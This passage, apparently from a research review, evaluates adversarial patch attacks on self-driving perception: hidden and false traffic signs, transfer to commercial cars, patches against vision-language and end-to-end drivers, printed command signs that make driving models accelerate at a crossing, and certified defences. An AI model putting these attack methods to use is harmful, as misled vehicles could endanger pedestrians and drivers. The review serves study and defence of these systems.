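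The survey's count dates from 2022, before the work on tracking and pedestrians. But much of the evidence still comes from one group. Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, co-authored the stop-sign study, the lane-centring study, *ControlLoc* and the survey. Replication by an unconnected laboratory would therefore be more useful than another attack from the same group.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

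Wang and colleagues could run a useful test without a car by replaying the exact sequence of hits and misses from their roadside videos, instead of discarding detections at random. If the unmodified attacks still caused no violations, the clustering of real misses would not matter much. If they did cause violations, the earlier reassuring result would have come partly from discarding detections at random.

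The stronger test is the closed-track drive proposed earlier, with the software in control of the car. Researchers would record the output of the detector, tracker, planner and controller at every frame to find where each error stopped propagating. They would drive at several speeds and braking rates, and repeat the runs with unaltered signs or shirts for comparison. For a hiding attack, the most informative measurement is the car's distance from the stop line when the tracker first picks up the sign, compared with the distance the car needs to stop.

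They would also need many more drives, because reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 30% one, as in the comparison of the two flowers, takes about 90 runs of each. If printed patches caused clearly more violations than the controls at ordinary speeds and with hard braking, the tracker and planner would not be enough protection. If violations occurred only with gentle braking or a tracker with a short memory, engineers could remove much of the danger by changing those settings, though a tracker with a longer memory would also keep false tracks for longer.

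## Whether patches work on cars with unknown software

An attacker targeting a production car usually has only a surrogate model to work with. Patches transfer fairly often between public detectors. On production cars, hiding attacks have mostly failed, while appearing attacks have succeeded more often in the few tests done.

### Why a pattern carries over and why it stops

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, which calls its attack AdvAD, describes a detector as three steps:

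f(x) = h(g(S(x)))

S resizes and pads the image, g extracts features, and h turns the features into boxes, labels and scores. A patch transfers if it still has its effect when the other model applies its own versions of all three.

Attackers benefit most from similarity in the features that detectors learn. Two detectors trained on photographs of stop signs both have to learn something about red octagons, whatever their architecture, so a pattern that exploits those features may work on both. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* offers some evidence from a test of a detector and 100 people on adversarial pictures of stop signs, each generated with one feature missing. When the lettering was missing, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of cases, but people did in only 19%. When the octagonal shape was missing,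 the detector's rate fell to 62%. The test used only three pictures for each missing feature, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the detector clearly relied on the lettering much less than people did.

A pattern can also exploit a quirk in one model's weights, in which case it fails on other models. The same researchers took a pattern that Zhao and colleagues had optimised to make YOLOv3 detect a stop sign, and pasted it into 1,000 scenes. YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in 98.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 20.4%, and six other detectors in 0.5% to 6.7%.

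Differences in S and h matter too. The car's software may shrink the frame more than the surrogate does, and a score that falls below one detector's threshold may still exceed another's. A vision-language driver may differ even more from the surrogate.

### Optimising on several detectors at once

AdvAD looks for weaknesses that detectors share by optimising one patch on several of them:

p* = arg min_p Σₘ αₘ Lₘ(x, p)

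Lₘ is the attacker's loss on detector m, and αₘ is that detector's weight. Using the weighted sum discourages patch detail that helps against one detector but hurts against another, much as expectation over transformation discourages detail that helps only from some camera positions.

The researchers used different combinations of three public detectors to compare patches made with and without a given detector. The table gives mean average precision on everyday photographs from COCO, a large public collection, with a patch in the centre of each detected object. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

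| Detector | Plain white patch | Patch optimised on the other two | Patch optimised on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8% | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6% | 33.9% | 29.4% |
| SSD | 52.1% | 32.1% | 30.7% |

The patches kept most of their effect on the detector left out of the optimisation, and including that detector lowered its score by only another 1 to 5 points. Some of these differences may be noise, because a patch optimised on YOLOv5 and SSD left YOLOv5 with a higher score (33.1%) than the patch optimised without YOLOv5 did.

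AdvAD also adjusts the weights αₘ during the optimisation, but removing this step raised the scores by only 0.4 points at most. Removing the smoothness penalty raised Faster R-CNN's score by 8.5 points but made almost no difference to SSD's.

These results are good evidence that patches transfer between well-known public models. They are weaker evidence that patches transfer to cars, because carmakers train on their own data and use their own cameras. The researchers also photographed printed patches, but they reported no success rate for those photographs and did not test a production car.

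### What average precision hides

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes another weakness of the scores in that table. Average precision usually counts a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Suppose a pedestrian is 200 pixels tall and the detector draws a box of the right width around only the top 80 pixels. The intersection over union is 80/200, or 0.4, so the score records a missed pedestrian and a false detection. The car still has a box where the person is standing and would presumably brake. A patch that breaks one box into several small ones can lower the score further without hiding anyone.

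The researchers propose a stricter measure that counts an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no predicted box touching them. The table shows the success rate by this measure for patches optimised on YOLOv2, averaged over eight image collections. T-SEA is an earlier attack designed to transfer to other detectors, and P³A is the researchers' own.

| Detector | Random pattern | T-SEA | P³A |
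|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 16% | 67% | 71% |
| YOLOv3 | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| YOLOv4 | 18% | 23% | 31% |
| YOLOv5 | 22% | 32% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 26% | 47% |
| SSD | 18% | 35% | 50% |

A random pattern succeeds in about a fifth of images, perhaps because it covers part of each person. The benefit of optimising the patch is therefore much smaller than the raw success rates. For P³A, it is 55 percentage points on the surrogate but about 13 on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5.

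An attack can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Compared with a random pattern, T-SEA's patch lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 82.5% to 53.4%, but raised the success rate, the stricter measure, only from 23% to 26%. The measures can also rank attacks differently. When the researchers optimised P³A and T-SEA on YOLOv3 and tested them on COCO photographs, P³A cut average precision to 24%, against 48% for T-SEA, but completely hid a person in fewer images (32% against 39%).

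The stricter measure has faults too. It gives a missed pedestrian far down the street the same weight as one in front of the bumper, and it counts a person as seen if a neighbour's bounding box touches them. It is also calculated on single images, so it doesn't account for the tracker. But it is closer to what a driver would care about, and AdvAD's results would be more informative if they included it.

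The same researchers say transfer fails partly because of image size. Attackers usually optimise patches on photographs about 600 pixels across, while the driving images in this study were 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide. A person 300 pixels tall in a 600-pixel photograph would be 208 pixels tall after the detector shrank the image to 416 pixels. In a 1,920-pixel frame shrunk to the same size, that person would be 65 pixels tall, and a patch covering a fifth of their height would be 13 pixels tall instead of about 42.

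P³A therefore adds blank borders to half of its training photographs, so that the people in them look as small as they would in a driving image. Its patches optimised on YOLOv2 had an average success rate of 48% on seven driving collections, compared with 36% for T-SEA. Part of that gain may come from P³A's different loss, which also penalises overlap with the true box. In the A4 test described earlier, patches from three older attacks hid the pedestrian for at most 0.4 seconds at a stretch, compared with 2.3 seconds for P³A.

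### Road stickers and a strip of tape

In the best-known early attack on a production car, the researchers could study the car's own system, so they did not have to transfer an attack from a surrogate model. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reported that stickers on the road made a Tesla Model S steer into the oncoming lane. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, the team had full access to the car's Autopilot computer, which ran software from 2018.

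The team at first found the lane recognition robust, but later sent Autopilot off course with three small stickers on the road. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* suggests that Tesla had trained the system on broken and partly hidden lane lines, and that its tolerance for incomplete lines made it more sensitive to misleading marks.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to, the South China Morning Post reported. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, nevertheless praised the work. In a second demonstration, the team set off the automatic wipers by showing the camera images of water. Tesla similarly objected that this required a television directly in front of the windscreen, according to Electrek. Tesla did fix a separate flaw that had let the team take over the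 steering, according to MIT Technology Review, but that attack was a conventional computer break-in that did not involve stickers.

Tesla's answer about the lane relies on the driver, not on the software resisting the attack. That is reasonable if the car drifts slowly, but less reassuring if it leaves its lane as quickly as in Sato and colleagues' tests on OpenPilot, where this took less than a second on average. The answer does not apply to a car without a driver.

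In 2020 the security company McAfee reported a cruder attack. Its researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85. The cruise control, which could set the car's speed from the sign, began to accelerate. Mobileye, which made the cameras, responded that the altered sign could confuse a person too. McAfee said that the newer Mobileye cameras it tried did not make the mistake, and Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras in new cars. The final version of the attack needed no optimised pattern, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' view that simple methods are often enough.

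Both demonstrations involved hardware or software that is now at least eight years old. They show that markings in the street could mislead a car sold to the public, but not how a current car would respond.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Before 2024, researchers had rarely tested printed-pattern attacks on sign recognition in commercial cars, and when they did, they tested only one model at a time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Ningfei Wang had also led the 2023 simulations in which five stop-sign attacks caused no violations.

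The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands in the United States. To protect the makers, the researchers list five models without revealing which four they tested. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, with one car doing both, giving five functions to attack. The researchers used the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between detection models in physical tests: Eykholt's stickers, a pattern by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE. They optimised each attack separately on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate.

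The researchers put the signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to detect an ordinary one, and continued past it at 5 mph. They drove each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign and just as it passes a speed-limit sign. With ordinary signs, the display was correct every time.

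| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign until passing it | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 18 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 6 of 18 |
| C2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| C3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 18 |
| C4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 18 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The stickers optimised on Faster R-CNN and Zhao's pattern optimised on YOLOv5 both hid the stop sign from C2, but each failed when optimised on the other detector. FTE, whose inventors had reported fooling a commercial car, failed on all four cars.

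The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%. Their average, 51.6%, is almost eight times the rate on the cars, but the papers measured how often public models missed the sign, while the rate on the cars is based on whole drives. Part of the gap would therefore remain even if the cars ran the same public detectors.

Three runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. At the 95% confidence level, an attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues say they cannot calculate significance for single combinations because the results did not vary, but exact binomial intervals like these do not require variation. Testing already took over two hours per car, and many more runs would have meant testing in changing light.

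They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because it counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

How much the 6.67% figure limits an attacker also depends on the attacker's method. Someone who puts up one patch and waits for mixed traffic would do badly, but someone who can rent a C2 and try six patterns on it would find two that worked every time. The attacker could see which patterns worked from the dashboard, without access to the model's weights. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer.

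### Cars that remember the sign

Wang and colleagues think the failures are partly due to a longer memory than that of ordinary trackers, which typically drop an object within three seconds. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute and cleared it only on passing that spot. The fourth, C1, had dropped it in every trial.

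This kind of memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. One detection is enough for the car to store a sign, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

Suppose an attack fails in every frame during the first half of a car's approach and works in every frame during the second half. Its average success rate per frame is 50%. A hiding attack would then succeed in 0% of drives, because the car detects the sign in the first half, stores it and displays it. An appearing attack would succeed in 100% of drives, because the car detects a false sign in the second half and stores that.

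For the general case, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n distance bands and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in band i. The chances of success for a whole drive are then

hiding: Πᵢ fᵢᵏ

appearing: 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)ᵏ

with k = d / (n × v × t). Here d is the length of the approach, v is the car's speed and t is how long the car must see a sign to remember it. The exponent k is the number of chances to detect the sign in each band. With five chances in all and a success rate of 50% at each, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3%, of drives and an appearing attack in 97%.

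They then applied the formulas to outdoor measurements of printed patterns against public detectors. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, Eykholt's stickers hid the sign in 57% of frames, but the formula estimates that they would succeed in only 6.6% of drives. For Zhao and colleagues' attacks on models the attacker had not seen, the formulas estimate success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear.

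The formulas show why memory should make hiding harder, but the car tests do not confirm that memory caused the attacks to fail. C1, the only car without this memory, resisted all 18 attacks, and both successful combinations were against a car that had it. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from the effects of other software differences.

The low speed of the tests probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, a hiding attack has to succeed about 22 times in a row at 5 mph and 4 times at 30 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time has a 10% chance of doing this at 5 mph and a 66% chance at 30 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore work at normal speeds.

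The hiding formula also counts an attack as failed when the car detects the sign too late to stop. At 30 mph, a car braking hard needs about 15 metres to stop, so a sign that first appears on the display 8 metres from the junction would not help a driver who was relying on it. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, Zhao's pattern hid the sign from YOLOv3 in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 metres, but in only 57% between 5 and 10 metres. If the car needs half a second to store a sign, the attack's chance of success under the formula is 50% over the full 30 metres, but 99% over the part where the car could still have stopped at the line.

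### Pictures that resemble signs

If one detection is enough, appearing attacks deserve more attention than hiding ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack*, published in November 2025, tested such an attack on two commercial systems. The researchers used a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from a written description. They adjusted the random noise the model starts from and its internal representation of the description, rather than individual pixels, until a detector reported the chosen sign. The result is a coherent picture, such as a sign-like shape with a cartoon figure where the lettering should be.

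These pictures transferred much better than pixel patterns. In the 1,000 pasted scenes, those optimised on YOLOv5 to be detected as a stop sign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average across eight detectors. The rate was lowest on DETR, at 42%. An earlier method that generated similar pictures without optimising them against a detector averaged 15.3%, so looking like a sign was not enough by itself.

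*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports that printed pictures made two commercial cars from leading brands display a false traffic sign in 97% of runs. The pictures were designed to be detected as a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers placed them in front of the car or to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory.

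This is the strongest published evidence in this report that a pattern made on a public model can fool cars with unknown software. The test covered only two cars and two kinds of sign on a sunny afternoon. An observer judged success from the display, so the test does not show that either car would have slowed down. In a separate simulation with a public driving system, the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, but it never stopped for the older patterns. The researchers say this is because the system detected the older patterns only when the car was already close.

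People were harder to fool than the cars. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary stop sign. Only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find it odd, though few would know what it was for.

The test on the two cars lacked a useful control, an unoptimised drawing with the shape and colours of a speed-limit sign. Public detectors mostly ignored unoptimised pictures, but a production system might not. If the cars also displayed a speed limit for the plain drawing, anyone with a printer could fool them without a surrogate model or any knowledge of machine learning.

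## Whether end-to-end and vision-language drivers are easier to mislead

Newer driving systems could be harder or easier to fool than older ones. They may be harder to fool because they have learned from whole scenes. For example, a vision-language driver may have learned that stop signs stand on poles at junctions, and that a person on a crossing matters more than a poster beside it, so it may discount an odd pattern.

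The other expectation is that end-to-end and vision-language drivers will be easier to fool, because they have fewer stages between perception and control. An end-to-end driver may have no tracker or rule-based planner to stop an error before it affects the brakes. The risk depends on which safeguards engineers keep around the network, since hand-written rules overrode the steering patches that Wong and colleagues tried on end-to-end drivers.

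### Three vision-language drivers in CARLA

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three drivers that use only cameras. Dolphins describes the scene and recommends an action in free-form text. OmniDrive produces text that includes three-dimensional coordinates. LeapVAD lists the critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, then decides with a fast process and a slower one that reasons at more length.

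In one scene, the car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walked across. A patch filling one square metre of an advertising panel on a bus shelter was meant to make the driver recommend accelerating. In the other scene, the car passed a billboard at 85 km/h. A patch measuring 2 metres by 1 was meant to make the driver recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

The researchers did not use the models' weights. They made small random changes to the patch, queried a model with each version, and moved the patch towards the versions whose answers came closest to a target sentence. For the crossing, that sentence advised accelerating because the road was clear. A text encoder converted the answer and the target into lists of numbers, e and e*, and the loss was

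L = 1 − (e · e*) / (|e| × |e*|)

The loss is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, which means the sentences have similar meanings. The same formula can therefore score models that phrase their answers very differently.

An attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended the chosen unsafe action. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the models' descriptions of the crossing mentioned a pedestrian.

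| Driver | Unsafe advice, no patch | Unsafe advice, crossing patch | Unsafe advice, highway patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that context protects a driver. LeapVAD mentioned a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended accelerating in 68.4%. Those shares total 116.6%, so it did both in at least 16.6% of frames. Some of that overlap may be an artefact, because the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing", which would also count a sentence saying that nobody was crossing.

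Over both scenes, the attacks succeeded 76.0%, 73.5% and 75.0% of the time against the three designs, each with a margin of 2 to 3 points, so the results do not show which design is safest. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each one connects vision to language, but the models also differ in their image encoders and training.

The researchers call the experiments closed loop, but they report only the models' text, not collisions, braking or paths. They printed no patches, and they leave a test with physical displays on a closed course to future work. They also report no control with an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern, so any bright panel might produce some of the effect. They mention querying only Dolphins during the optimisation. If they used the same patches on OmniDrive and LeapVAD, the patches transferred almost perfectly, which would be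 surprising given how much patches weaken when transferred between ordinary detectors.

The reported timings are also hard to reconcile. At 85 km/h, the car takes 3.4 seconds to cover the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible. The researchers took a frame every half second, which would give seven frames, but they report 8 to 12 per drive and an average of 7.8 consecutive frames of unsafe advice from LeapVAD on the highway. They also appear to report that the attacks failed beyond 30 metres, a distance the car covers in 1.3 seconds. Unless the car slowed down sharply, these figures can't all be right. Their conclusion that a vote over three to five frames would not help depends on these figures.

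### A faint patch on general-purpose models

*PhysPatch* tests 12 general-purpose multimodal models, such as GPT-4o, by showing them street scenes and asking questions about driving. The researchers left out the vision-language drivers Dolphins and DriveLM because they considered models tuned for driving overfitted to particular datasets. The results therefore apply to models that a developer might build a driver on, not to finished drivers.

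The attack chooses the patch's place, shape and content together:

- **Place.** GPT-4o receives the scene divided into numbered regions and picks a flat, unobstructed surface where someone could paint an advertisement, such as the side of a parked vehicle.
- **Shape.** A program starts with a round area on that surface, favours the parts where the gradient shows that a change would help most, and trims the area until it covers about 1% of the image.
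- **Content.** The program adjusts the pixels in that area until three public image encoders give the scene features similar to those of a picture of a stop sign. The attacker relies on the target models having learned similar features.

Each colour value may change by at most 16 of its 255 steps, so in the digital tests the attack is closer to a pixel-level attack on a small area than to a sticker of any colour.

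The main test used 992 frames without stop signs from nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban drives. The researchers asked each model to describe the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. GPT-4o rated how closely the answer matched the target description from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for success. In a second test, each model chose between braking, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going straight on, and gave a reason. Here, an attack succeeded only if the model stopped the car because of a stop sign.

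| Model | False stop sign described | Car stopped for a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.1% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5% | 14.1% |

Without the patch, no model described a stop sign. The two columns are close, which suggests that a model that describes the false sign usually acts on it. However, the first question may encourage the error because it calls for a single influential object, while a driver normally has to weigh everything in view.

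Two older attacks, which the researchers adapted from object detection, succeeded against GPT-4o less than 2% of the time. The researchers held those attacks to the same limit of 16 steps, whereas patches against detectors normally use the full range of colours, so the result doesn't show that newer models ignore such patches.

Choosing the shape added little, since using a plain square lowered the success rate on GPT-4o only from 40.3% to 37.9%. The researchers gave every attack in the comparison the same region, so their results don't show how much the choice of location contributes.

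They also printed patches for 10 real scenes and photographed them. Across four models, the attack succeeded in 15 of 40 cases in digital form and 8 of 40 in print. GPT-4o reported the false sign in two of the ten printed scenes (95% confidence interval 3% to 56%). No car drove past the patches. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the large gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that these rates may not apply to their successors.

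### Planners that score candidate paths

*Off the Rails* covers end-to-end drivers that do not use language. Its attack, DERAIL, targets four planners. Each one turns the camera images into features arranged like a map seen from above, then scores a fixed set of candidate paths and outputs the one with the highest score, with no separate rule to check that the path is safe. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 paths and refines them. The other three, all versions of a planner called GTRS, choose from 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 paths.

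The set of candidate paths already contains many dangerous ones, so an attacker doesn't have to invent one. Suppose the path that brakes behind a lorry scores 5.0 and the path that runs into it scores 4.8. If the attack lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.10, the system chooses the dangerous path, which now scores 4.90 against 4.85.

The researchers put this in general terms. If a change of size d in the features can move any score by at most K × d, an attack can close a gap of m between two paths only if

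2 × K × d > m

They call this condition sufficient for a switch, but their proof shows only that it is necessary. K is the most a score can move per unit of change, so a small gap makes a switch possible without guaranteeing one.

DERAIL uses gradients to push the planned path forward, sideways or into abrupt braking. It raised the collision rate of the planner GTRS-Dense to 25.8%. An earlier attack with the same pixel budget maximised the planner's training loss instead and left the rate at 7.5%, about the same as without an attack. A tester who had tried only the earlier attack would therefore have thought the planner robust.

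The researchers tested the same four planners against pixel changes to the front camera image, recomputed for each frame, and against a fixed patch pasted onto a vehicle ahead. They optimised one patch for each recorded drive. The table gives collision rates because the study's "attack success rate" counts any drop in a driving score, and by that measure even a random patch succeeded 42% to 55% of the time.

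| Planner | No pixel attack | Pixel attack | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The rates without an attack differ between the two tests partly because the patch test needed scenes with a suitable vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead. The optimised patch clearly affected DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug more than a random patch did. It hardly affected GTRS-DP, the planner with the most collisions under the pixel attack.

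One possible reason is the difference in how much of the image each attack can alter. The pixel attack can change everything from the front camera, which supplies about half of the planner's stitched image. The patch covers half the height and half the width of one vehicle. If the vehicle appears 400 pixels wide and 320 tall, the patch covers about 1% of the stitched image. The software then shrinks the image to about a third of its width, which reduces the patch from 200 pixels wide to about 65. A planner that combines evidence from the whole view may tolerate one corrupted region but still choose a different path when thousands of faint changes all push its scores in the same direction.

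Another possible reason is that the attack must use one pattern for every frame. To help separate the two reasons, the researchers optimised a single faint change to the whole front image and applied it to every frame.

| Planner | No attack | One fixed change | New change in each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.9% | 34.7% | 44.3% |
| GTRS-DP | 14.7% | 44.7% | 54.1% |
| GTRS-Aug | 13.8% | 36.0% | 44.6% |
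| GTRS-Dense | 11.1% | 15.2% | 37.3% |

Using the same change in every frame harmed GTRS-DP nearly as much as using a new one each time. Its resistance to the patch therefore probably comes from the patch's small area, its position, or a poor search for the pattern, rather than from the need to commit to one pattern. For GTRS-Dense, however, fixing the change removed most of the attack's effect, so a street attacker would be at a disadvantage even with a much larger surface.

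These collisions come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives. The planner receives recorded images and outputs a path, and a simulator moves the car along that path among the recorded traffic. As in other tests on recordings, the planner never receives an image from the car's new position, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the planner would recover from the mistake. The recorded drivers also can't brake or swerve to avoid the car. The researchers evaluated each patch on the same recording they had used to optimise it, so its effect on another street is unknown.

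### Signs that the model reads

A vision-language driver can also be misled by signs because it understands what they say. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised signs with readable words that a model takes as commands. One of their targets was DriveLM, which answers a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. They ran it with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B. In the test scene, the car is stopped at a crossing while people walk across the road. The correct action is to brake, but the attacker wants the car to accelerate.

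A sign of this kind works through the meaning of its words, whereas an adversarial patch works through its texture. Blurring or poor printing can spoil a patch's pattern, but "Proceed" is still the same word in another typeface or size. Burbano and colleagues report that the attack works in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish. An ordinary sign detector may mistake such a sign for something else, but it cannot follow written instructions.

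A sign's appearance still matters, though. In the researchers' examples, DriveLM correctly stayed stopped for the pedestrians when shown signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed". The same word in different colours made it drive on. This gives some support to the idea that context protects a driver, but it also shows that a change of colour can be enough to overcome that protection.

The search for an effective sign has two stages and needs no access to the target model's weights. A second language model proposes short commands and builds a list, using feedback on which ones the target followed. A program then samples combinations of command, lettering colour and background colour, keeps the best and samples more like them. It scores each combination on several images so that the sign does not depend on one exact view.

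The signs made GPT-4o choose the dangerous action in 81.8% of tests on the images used in the search. On new images the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. For InternVL, a smaller model, the rate was 51.3% with a sign and 33.1% without one, a difference of about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carry over to new images better with GPT-4o because it is better at recognising text. If so, making a model better at recognising text could make this attack easier.

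The test on new images compares the optimised signs only with no sign. It doesn't include a plain sign with the same word, so it can't separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of showing any instruction.

The DriveLM figures come from signs added to digital images. The researchers also printed signs and tested them on a small robot car that had a front camera and ran a variation of DriveLM. They report success rates of at least 87% under varied light and viewing conditions. This is evidence that the words still work after being printed and captured by a real camera, steps that often weaken a patch.

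The robot car result is not evidence that cars on sale are vulnerable. The robot car did not run a carmaker's software. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could query the model and knew its task and standing instructions, which a carmaker might keep secret. A production car may not use a language model at all, or may use it only to advise a separate planner, as in some designs that Hu and colleagues describe. Even if the model did output a command to accelerate, an emergency braking system that doesn't read signs could still stop the car for the pedestrians.

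### A fair comparison with older designs

None of these four studies tested a conventional chain of detector, tracker and planner under the same attack. Their success rates don't show which kind of system is easier to mislead, because the studies counted different outcomes: unsafe advice in a frame, a false object in a description, a simulated collision and an obeyed command. A vision-language driver that gives bad advice in 75% of frames is not necessarily more dangerous than a detector that misses a sign in 60%.

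To compare the designs, researchers would need to test a conventional pipeline, an end-to-end driver and a vision-language driver on the same drives in one simulator. All three should have the same cameras and complete the routes about equally well without a patch. The researchers would also need to optimise a separate patch for each system, with the same size limit, knowledge of the model and number of trials. Otherwise, a patch made for the detector might fail on the newer drivers simply because it wasn't made for them. They would then render each patch in the scene and let the system it was made for control the car.

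Tests should measure what the car does, such as crossing the stop line or leaving its lane, and compare this with drives past a random pattern and past an unaltered surface. Each system should also drive once with its safety rules and once without them. If the conventional pipeline resists patches only while its tracker and rules are on, and an end-to-end driver does equally well once similar rules are added, the protection comes from those rules rather than the conventional design.

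Researchers could test the effect of context by moving one pattern between a believable place, such as a signpost at a junction, and an unlikely one, such as the side of a van, while keeping its size and angle in the image the same. If context helps the vision-language driver reject misplaced patterns, it should respond much less to the pattern on the van than to the one on the signpost, and this difference should be larger than the detector's. Readable signs need a separate test comparing the optimised sign, a plain sign with the same words, and a sign in the same colours with meaningless letters. If a system drives on for the first two but not the third, it is responding to the words.

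The same prints would then need the closed-track test proposed earlier, because a simulator could exaggerate the difference between the designs if one handles artificial images better than the others.

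## Whether defences can remove the danger

Most defences exploit a physical limit on the attacker. The patch covers only part of the image, so software can mask it or limit its influence. It usually looks unlike its surroundings, so a filter can find it. It also has to mislead the car for many frames, while other sensors measure the same scene. Each kind of defence stops some attacks but reduces accuracy or adds computing time, and an attacker who knows about a filter can often design a patch that gets past it.

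### Proving that a small patch cannot change the answer

Most defences have only been shown to stop particular attacks, and a better attack may later defeat them. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the attacker prints on it. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) surveys 17 certified defences and finds that they all rely on bound propagation, small receptive fields or masking.

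Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could take for any patch content. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no patch content can change the answer. Training takes so much computation that the only defence of this type can't handle high-resolution images.

Defences with small receptive fields make many local predictions, each from a small part of the image, and count them as votes. Suppose there are 49 votes and a patch can affect at most 9. If 35 votes are for "stop" and 14 are for "speed limit", an attacker who switches 9 votes still leaves "stop" ahead by 26 to 23. But using so little of the image for each vote lowers accuracy. According to the survey, these defences classify about 50–70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with over 80% for the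 best ordinary classifiers.

Masking avoids most of that loss. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's answers. In a simplified example, a picture of a stop sign is divided into 13 columns, and the patch is at most two columns wide. Four masks, each four columns wide, overlap by one column, so any such patch fits completely under at least one of them. The attacker puts the patch on columns 8 and 9, and it makes the classifier answer "speed limit" whenever any of it is visible.

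| Columns covered | Patch visible | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | Speed limit |
| 4–7 | Yes | Speed limit |
| 7–10 | No | Stop |
| 10–13 | Yes | Speed limit |

A majority vote would give the wrong answer here, so the program checks the prediction that differs from the rest. It keeps columns 7–10 covered and adds each of the four masks in turn. The patch stays hidden throughout, so the classifier outputs "stop" every time and the program returns that label.

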